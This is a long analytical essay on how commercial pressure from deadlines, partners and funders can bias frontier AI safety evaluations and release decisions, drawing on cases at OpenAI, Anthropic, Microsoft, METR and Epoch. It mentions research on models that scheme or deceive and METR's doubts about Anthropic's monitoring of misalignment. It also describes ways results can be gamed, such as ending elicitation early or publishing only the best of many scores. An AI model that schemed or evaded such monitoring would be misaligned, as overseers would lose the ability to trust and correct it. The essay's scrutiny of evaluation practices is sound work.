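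Carpenter later had to correct the data in a dispute with the FDA. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said that the FDA had missed many too. In the revised analysis, the rate of safety problems among 226 other drugs rose from 3% to 5%. Two percentage points of 226 is between four and five drugs, so the missing warnings could account for the whole increase. Carpenter released the raw data so that others could check it. The revised analysis still found a link between deadlines and safety problems, but with so few cases, a handful of warnings can noticeably change the results.

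Reviewers might also leave the most difficult drugs until last, and these could have had more problems however long the review took. The comparison group partly addresses this concern because it included drugs that the FDA approved after missing its deadline. Those drugs were probably difficult too, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have had just as many problems. But the comparison group had fewer, perhaps because reviewers used the extra time to resolve their doubts.

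The deadlines applied to all companies' drugs, so the study does not show that a particular company influenced the FDA's decision. It suggests that an agreed date can weaken a safety review even if nobody asks for a favourable answer. A launch date promised to a large customer could have a similar effect by cutting an AI lab's testing short.

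## Where commercial interests can enter AI safety evaluations

An AI lab makes many decisions when it evaluates a model, including how long to test it. If the lab is testing whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, its wish to release the model could influence every step of the evaluation. Some steps leave better evidence of that influence than others.

### From the choice of threat to the written conclusion

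The lab first decides which dangers to look for. It could leave out a danger the model is likely to pose, or define one so narrowly that the model is sure to pass. For example, it could test what the model knows about viruses but not whether the model can help troubleshoot a failed experiment. If the lab publishes and dates its list of dangers, outsiders can at least see the changes. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI publicly removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. The removal alone does not show that the reason was commercial.

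A danger is harder to notice if it was never on the list of risks to evaluate. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra works for METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced models.

The evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Public models refuse most dangerous requests, so evaluators often use a "helpful-only" version that answers anything. They may also give the model software tools, train it further on biology or let it attempt each task many times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20. A team that hopes for a low score therefore has a reason to stop early. The lab's logs could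 show how many attempts the team made and how much computing power it used. A useful comparison would be the effort the same lab put into a maths or coding benchmark that it wanted to win.

An evaluator can still report a quick test honestly by admitting its limits. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and said they could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

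The time available limits how much elicitation evaluators can do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight developers in late 2025. The longest continuous access an outside evaluator had before a release was between two and three weeks at OpenAI, between three and five weeks at Google DeepMind, and more than five weeks at xAI. The institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

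Comparing the dates on which evaluators' access began and ended with the launch date would show whether a lab had rushed the testing. These dates can also show that results came too late to inform a decision. Outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company, so their full results could not have informed that deployment.

Labs often keep training a model until shortly before release, so evaluators may receive an early version that is weaker than the final one. A lab in a hurry could keep the old result instead of having the final version tested. Every version has an identifier, which the lab can publish with the result to show which one was tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had an early version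 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A test score means little until the lab decides what score would be alarming. The lab could set this threshold after seeing the result, or word it vaguely enough to interpret later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be sensible, and if the lab dates both the change and the test, outsiders can check which came first.

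Even a threshold fixed in advance leaves room for disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Careful, unbiased readers can disagree about a case like this, but a lab that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the interpretation that the threshold has not been crossed.

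Finally, commercial interests can enter when someone writes the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI labs founded, lists common flaws in safety reasoning, including treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none, and using supportive data while dismissing contrary findings. Readers can catch these flaws if they can compare the evaluator's own results with the lab's summary. They could not do this for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the company did not name its outside evaluators, and its own experts rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports.

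In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR updated its review in response to Anthropic's planned changes to the report, and published both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences.

Any of these signs could have an innocent cause, since a tired team also stops early and an overworked one forgets to retest the final version. The direction of the mistakes is more informative than any single mistake. Careless teams should exaggerate a danger about as often as they understate it, while teams that want to ship would mostly make errors that make release easier.

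### FrontierMath and OpenAI's funding

The closest documented parallels to sponsorship bias in AI involve capability scores, which labs use to promote their models, rather than safety findings. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original maths problems that can take specialists hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had helped support the benchmark's creation.

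OpenAI had commissioned and paid for most of the problems, and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, so some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. To check for such training, Epoch decided to withhold about 50 solutions from OpenAI.

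When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran the test itself and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% that had made the news. The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated. The released o3 was a different version, which OpenAI said it had tuned for speed and everyday use. In its own test, OpenAI may also have let the model use more computing power on each problem or given it better tools. The two organisations used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score for o3 that was close to Epoch's figure.

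Ordinary choices about version, effort and test questions were probably enough to make a score two and a half times as high, without anyone inventing a result. In a test of dangerous abilities, a lab could use the same kinds of choices to lower the score.

Epoch has since disclosed on its website that OpenAI funded and owns the problems. It also runs FrontierMath on new models itself, so readers can compare a lab's figure with Epoch's, although Epoch built the test with OpenAI's money.

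### Private testing on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few large developers could improve their scores on Chatbot Arena by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing the score of only one. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released its Llama 4 models.

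Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. If a lab enters 27 identical models and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

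The organisation behind the leaderboard replied that private testing was open to every developer and that it had described the practice publicly. It also argued that new votes after a model's release soon remove the advantage. That is a good answer for the long run, but most publicity comes in the first few days. Several of the critics had their own interest because they worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

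In April 2025 Meta promoted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The organisers said that Meta had not followed their policy in the way they expected, and they tightened the rules. They have since turned the leaderboard into a company, which began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. The company could now lose fees if it upsets the labs it ranks.

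A lab testing for dangerous abilities could do the equivalent of Meta's private tests by trying several sets of safeguards, or several versions of a test, and publishing only the most reassuring result. Readers would need the full list of tests to notice the omission, as they would with unpublished drug trials.

### What outside evaluators need from labs

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be free from undue influence and also able to run and repeat their tests over time. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. An evaluator in London or San Francisco that needs a lab's permission to access an unreleased model has a milder form of the same problem.

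OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about how the company pays outside evaluators. OpenAI offers all of them payment, as money or free use of its models, and some decline it. Payment never depends on the result. But that rule covers only the current job, so an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still worry about how the lab will receive a critical report.

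Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published do not limit its reasons for refusing. The excerpts define confidential information to include the unreleased model's outputs, the evaluator's work and the terms of the agreement, so if OpenAI blocked a report, the evaluator might not be free to explain the contract that allowed it.

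Once a model is public, evaluators can publish independent tests of the released version without OpenAI's permission. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model could therefore come out later if the public version had the same problem. If OpenAI fixed the problem or never released the model, the finding could stay private.

Some outside evaluators also have a direct commercial interest in the model. Microsoft's AI Red Team was one of the groups that tested GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies. Accenture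 is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when Claude sells, and a rule about equity does not cover that.

### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. According to its donation page, METR cannot accept gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. This rule appears to have become stricter. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in an online post that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the donations made up no more than half of its funding. Barnes also named free model access as a conflicting incentive, since several labs let METR use their models for its own research as well as for evaluations.

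The donation rule does not cover investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $548,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor who may profit from Anthropic's success has therefore supported one of its main evaluators, although nothing suggests that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's findings.

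METR's freedom to publish has varied from project to project. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own posts, gives the terms of that pilot. In September METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It then completed two larger projects on Anthropic: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

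| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models and some non-public evidence | It approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but could not edit the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's answers and test scores, plus ten working days of model access | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off the final text |
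| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, and did neither |
| AI research assessment, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR likely let Anthropic edit the text because it needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the model before its release. METR was not paid for the September work, so money cannot explain the decision.

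In October Anthropic gave METR much closer access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The employees should learn far more this way than from a written report, but they will also see Anthropic's staff every day and need the company's goodwill to keep their access.

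Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. That seems a fair assessment of METR's independence in appearance, but it doesn't establish how METR actually behaves.

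Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against people, has worked under OpenAI's approval rule and published its report on the o1 model after OpenAI had reviewed it. OpenAI does not say which evaluators decline payment, so it is unclear from its account whether Apollo was paid. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI also published joint research on training models to scheme less. If Apollo later tests a model trained this way, it will partly be reviewing its own work, which auditing rules treat as a separate threat to independence.

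The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Taxpayers pay for it, and its staff must follow civil service rules on declaring financial interests, so it is much less exposed to influence from fees and donors than the other two. But it is not a regulator, and labs choose whether to let it test unreleased models. The British government also wants the labs to do business in Britain. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British computing infrastructure and closer cooperation with the institute.

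### SaferAI and its funders

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, is an example of how hard it is to assess a donor's influence. It consistently rates Anthropic highest. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and has an observer's seat on Anthropic's board. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

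Anthropic announced Tallinn's investment in 2021, so it is well established. The claims about SaferAI's funding and advisers rest mainly on the newsletter, which contains numerical errors. It describes a pledge worth $37.8 billion as about seven times $336 million, but the pledge is more than 100 times that amount. It also reports that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it gives (2.2, then 1.9, then the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two reductions, and the second may partly reflect a change of scale.

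The two reductions are still some evidence that SaferAI does not simply favour Anthropic. Anthropic's first place is harder to interpret, since Anthropic may deserve it. One check is another organisation's ratings. The Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic first in late 2025, but Tallinn co-founded that institute. In a field this small, it can be hard to find a second opinion from people with no connection to the first.

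The newsletter describes the same problem among larger donors. It estimates that 30% to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that this had affected any grant.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic in October 2026

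METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that evaluators are not afraid to offend labs. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. In the review, Jurkovic and colleagues said this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

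The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review. It asked for changes, but METR says these led only to minor clarifications and improvements to its method, and that it changed none of its conclusions. METR kept its access despite the criticism. Anthropic announced the closer arrangement with METR on 15 October, five days before the review came out, and had probably seen a draft by then. METR's May and November reviews were also critical.

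This is good evidence that dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR disagreed with a lab's main conclusion. Anthropic could accept harsh criticism of its methods because METR still agreed that the risk was low, and that agreement is more convincing from a critical evaluator. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would do Anthropic far more harm, and the October review made no such finding.

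The review also covers one unusually open lab and one evaluator with an unusually strong reputation. Smaller evaluators with fewer donors may be more cautious. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for labs to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

### A study that could measure the bias

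Researchers could measure how far a developer's interest affects its findings by having the developer and an outside team run the same dangerous-capability test on the same model. Both teams would first register the model version, tasks, scoring rules and pass mark, and commit to publishing every result. The Frontier Model Forum already describes a simpler version of this, which it calls replication testing. It warns that small changes to a question's wording, the scoring or the model's settings can alter the outcome. Without a fixed protocol, a comparison could therefore end in a dispute like the one over o3's maths scores.

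However, a protocol that fixed every choice would also remove most opportunities for bias, so the study would need two rounds. In the first, both teams would follow identical instructions, which would show how much their results differ because of chance and equipment. In the second, each team would get the same time and computing power but decide for itself how to draw out the model's abilities. If the developer's scores were lower only in the second round, its choices would be the likely reason.

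The developer's team might simply be better or worse at testing than the outsiders. To allow for this, both teams could also test a comparison model in which neither has a stake, such as an openly available one from a company that does not compete with the developer. The estimate of bias would then be:

B = (developer's score − outsider's score, own model) − (developer's score − outsider's score, comparison model)

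Suppose the developer finds that its own model completes 40% of the dangerous tasks and the outsider finds 48%. On the comparison model, the developer finds 52% and the outsider 50%. Then B = (40 − 48) − (52 − 50) = −10, so the completion rate the developer found for its own model is 10 percentage points lower than expected from the developer's testing skill.

A developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, which should raise the model's score. On a danger test, where the developer may want a low score, this skill would counteract the bias, so a study of the bias would tend to understate it. On a maths benchmark, skill and bias would both raise the score, and the study could not separate their effects. This is a good reason to measure bias on danger tests directly, even though capability scores are easier to obtain.

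The study would have to be large. With success rates near 50% and 100 independent attempts by each team on each model, the margin of error on B would be about ±20 points. Detecting a bias of 5 points reliably would take roughly 3,100 attempts in each of the four groups. Fewer would be enough if both teams used the same tasks, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. Automated tests could be run that many times, but trials with people in a real laboratory could not.

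A cheaper experiment could examine the last two steps, setting the pass mark and drawing the conclusion. Researchers would give lab employees and outside experts the same test results, with the model's name removed, and ask whether the model had crossed a threshold. They could tell a randomly chosen half of each group that the model was due to launch next week and the other half that it was an early prototype. Any consistent difference between the halves would be an effect of what they were told about the launch. This resembles the experiment in which auditors imagined working for either a company or an investor.

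Neither design would show whether a commercial partner was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to compare the gap between the developer's and outsiders' evaluations for models with a contractual deadline or financing target with the same gap for models without one. Each lab releases only a few major models a year, so the comparison would require several labs and probably several years. The labs would also have to agree to take part, and those that expected an embarrassing result would have the most reason to refuse.

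## How partners and customers can affect the decision to release a model

Even after an unbiased evaluation, a lab must decide how much risk to accept. If testers estimate a 3% chance of a serious accident, someone has to weigh that risk against what the lab would lose by delaying the release. Partners and customers can change how much the lab would lose, and so influence the decision without affecting the evaluation.

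### A simple release rule

Suppose a lab considers only its own money. It can release a model now, with probability *p* of an accident, or spend three months removing the danger. If the delay costs *C* and an accident would cost the lab *H*, releasing now is cheaper on average when:

p < C / H

To take invented figures, if delaying a model costs a lab $200 million and an accident would cost it $10 billion, the lab releases the model whenever it thinks the chance of an accident is below 2%. If an investor has also promised $500 million on condition that the model is out by the end of the quarter, the delay costs $700 million, and the lab accepts any risk below 7% even though the model is no safer than before.

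How far the threshold moves depends on how badly the lab needs the payment. A lab that misses the date keeps the shares it would have given the investor and can sell them to somebody else. If replacing the money costs an extra 5%, the lab loses $25 million and its threshold rises only to 2.25%. A lab that would go bankrupt without the payment could lose far more than $500 million, and might accept a risk well above 7%.

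The same payment also matters less to a very valuable lab. Nolan put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026. If an accident destroyed a tenth of that value, and a delay cost a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the threshold would be about 1.8%. Losing the $500 million payment as well would raise it to about 2.3%.

The rule holds only if waiting removes the whole danger, which it rarely does. If waiting three more months would cut the risk from 6% to 5%, the delay would cost the lab in the first example $200 million and save it an expected $100 million. The lab would therefore release the model even though the 6% risk is three times the 2% threshold.

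*H* can include lawsuits, fines and damage to reputation, though these are hard to estimate. Moral objections don't fit into *H*, because some managers would refuse to take a 1% chance of killing people however much a delay cost. A law may also forbid the release outright.

The most serious omission is harm to others. A company's shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage it does. If the accident in the example would cost the world $100 billion, and the lab would bear a tenth of that, the threshold for everyone together is 0.2%, assuming the delay costs nobody else anything. The investor's $500 million does not change that figure, because the investor keeps whatever the lab does not receive.

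### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft have the longest record of any lab and partner, and their contract may have limited one of OpenAI's safety commitments. In the "merge and assist" clause of its charter, OpenAI promised that if another developer came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can), it would stop competing with that developer and help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had pushed for the clause. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Amodei wrote in his notes that he discovered, as Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so the contract would be better evidence than his notes.

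Microsoft and OpenAI later created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in other products. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this in the same article, saying that the Indian tests had used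 no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

After a New Yorker investigation appeared in April 2026, Microsoft changed part of its account and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* covers the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

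That settles which model Microsoft used. The claim that the test lacked approval still comes from former OpenAI insiders and the journalists who interviewed them, but several of their accounts agree. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the board about it. One director, Tasha McCauley, found out informally after a board meeting.

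Microsoft reportedly overrode OpenAI's advice again a few months later. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft that an early version of the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft launched Bing Chat anyway in February 2023, and the chatbot told some users that it wanted to be human.

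In both cases the partner had the model and could release it in its own product, so it apparently did not need to change the lab's mind. A lab in that position can complain or try to cut off a company that supplies its money and computing power. If the insiders are right, the joint board gave OpenAI a say over Microsoft's launches that it could not or would not enforce. The known harm was minor, but a more dangerous model could have reached the public in the same way.

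Other reported failures of the safety board had no obvious connection with Microsoft. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had also wrongly said the company's lawyers considered a review of another model unnecessary. These accounts suggest that OpenAI's management had its own reasons to hurry.

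### Microsoft and the crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had no seat on the board. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had projected a $92 billion return on the investment. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since testified that the company had taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI's research, according to GeekWire.

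According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had a backup plan within 24 hours to take OpenAI's top executives and many of its staff into an organisation that Microsoft would control. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The American Bazaar also reported Nadella's testimony that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible, so the directors risked being left with a company that had hardly any staff if they used that power.

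OpenAI's staff and Microsoft both pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within days. On 21 November, before he returned, Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text message. GeekWire published the names after the messages became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Smith thought the economist Larry Summers was "too risky", but Summers became a director.

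Microsoft could therefore influence the board but not control it. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored the suggestions. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that safety had not seemed to be the problem and that the aim was a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

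The crisis changed who oversaw safety, though nothing in this evidence shows Microsoft asking for a weaker safety review or a faster launch. McCauley, who resigned after Altman's return, testified that the directors' concerns had included Altman's resistance to oversight. The Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the court that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Even if Microsoft wanted only stability, it may have helped to remove directors who were more likely to question a release.

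During the crisis, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and complained that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft then obtained its observer's seat on the board, which let it attend meetings but not vote.

### What the Musk trial settled

Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported.

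The trial's documents and sworn testimony are more useful than its verdict, but lawyers chose them to win an argument about a charity's assets. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. The principle is sensible, but Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and Schizer was responding to facts that Musk's lawyers had said to assume. The testimony is therefore not independent evidence that OpenAI skipped a review.

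### Who can vote at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to keep its partners' money separate from formal power. Its registration statement describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
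| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

A partner with Class N shares cannot vote against a director who delays a model. If it sells the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but the founders can still outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But Microsoft had influence at OpenAI in 2023 without a vote, because of what it could offer the staff.

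Anthropic's share structure does not restrict what a partner can do as a supplier or reseller. A cloud company could decline to provide extra capacity, offer worse prices in the next contract or promote another lab's models to its customers. PitchBook (2026) points out that if Amazon or Google pulled back, it would hurt both Anthropic's funding and its revenue.

The structure also does little to limit the influence of the founders' own interests. They hold most of the general votes, and the chief executive is one of the two people who make the final decision on a risk report. The trust can replace a majority of the directors if it thinks executives have become reckless, but this is a slow way to stop a particular launch.

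### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI also puts a body with a public mission above its business, but that body has a large financial interest in the company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns a minority stake in OpenAI, and Piedmont Exedra reported that the stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. The foundation's charitable work therefore depends on OpenAI's value, whereas Anthropic's trust gets no financial return from its Class T shares.

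Altman, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo sit on the foundation's board. Taylor co-founded the AI company Sierra, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Both companies have built products on AI labs' models, so Taylor and D'Angelo have customer ties that can bring a board both useful knowledge and a conflict of interest.

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on the risks of powerful AI, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman, an original member, left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee has more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust must approve a decision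 only in narrow circumstances.

A committee can use such a power only if it learns about problems in time. McCauley testified that OpenAI's earlier structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but relied on management to keep the board informed. The India test is an example of how that reliance can fail. Nadella said that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026. If it had none, its directors would have depended heavily for information on the company they were overseeing.

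### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Labs sometimes refuse an important customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes both positions.

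Anthropic would not give way, and in February 2026 the government declared it a supply chain risk. The company challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and ban Anthropic's products from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

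The $200 million contract would have been only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, even if it had all been paid in one year. The ban probably costs Anthropic more than the lost contract, because defence contractors cannot use Claude for their Pentagon work either. Anthropic could not have known exactly how far the government would go, but it kept its position after the threat became real.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue over a principle, but weaker evidence about its release decisions, because the argument concerned what a customer could do with a model already on sale. Nobody asked Anthropic to shorten a test or hide a result. The Pentagon also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Amazon could stop buying from Anthropic, but it could not order other companies to stop using Claude in government work.

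### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited sales of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too good at hacking for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, some of them its commercial partners, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. About 50 partners used the model and found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post that summarises Anthropic's statements. Anthropic also said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such models widely.

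In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on models this capable therefore lasted about two months, roughly as long as the delay in the release rule above. Anthropic accepted this delay while competing with OpenAI and Google for customers.

It is unclear how much money Anthropic gave up by holding the model back. A lab that is short of computing power loses less by doing this, because it can sell the same capacity to users of its other models. Anthropic may have had little capacity to spare in April, since it had to rent expensive extra capacity later in the year. The announcement also brought publicity, and early access was valuable to the partners that received it.

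Those partners had their own reasons to favour caution, and their interests happened to coincide with the public's. A company that runs a large cloud service or sells widely used software would be an obvious target if criminals had a model like Mythos. In terms of the release rule, some of the harm would fall on Anthropic's investors and customers, so they could be expected to support a delay.

### Customers who want reliable products

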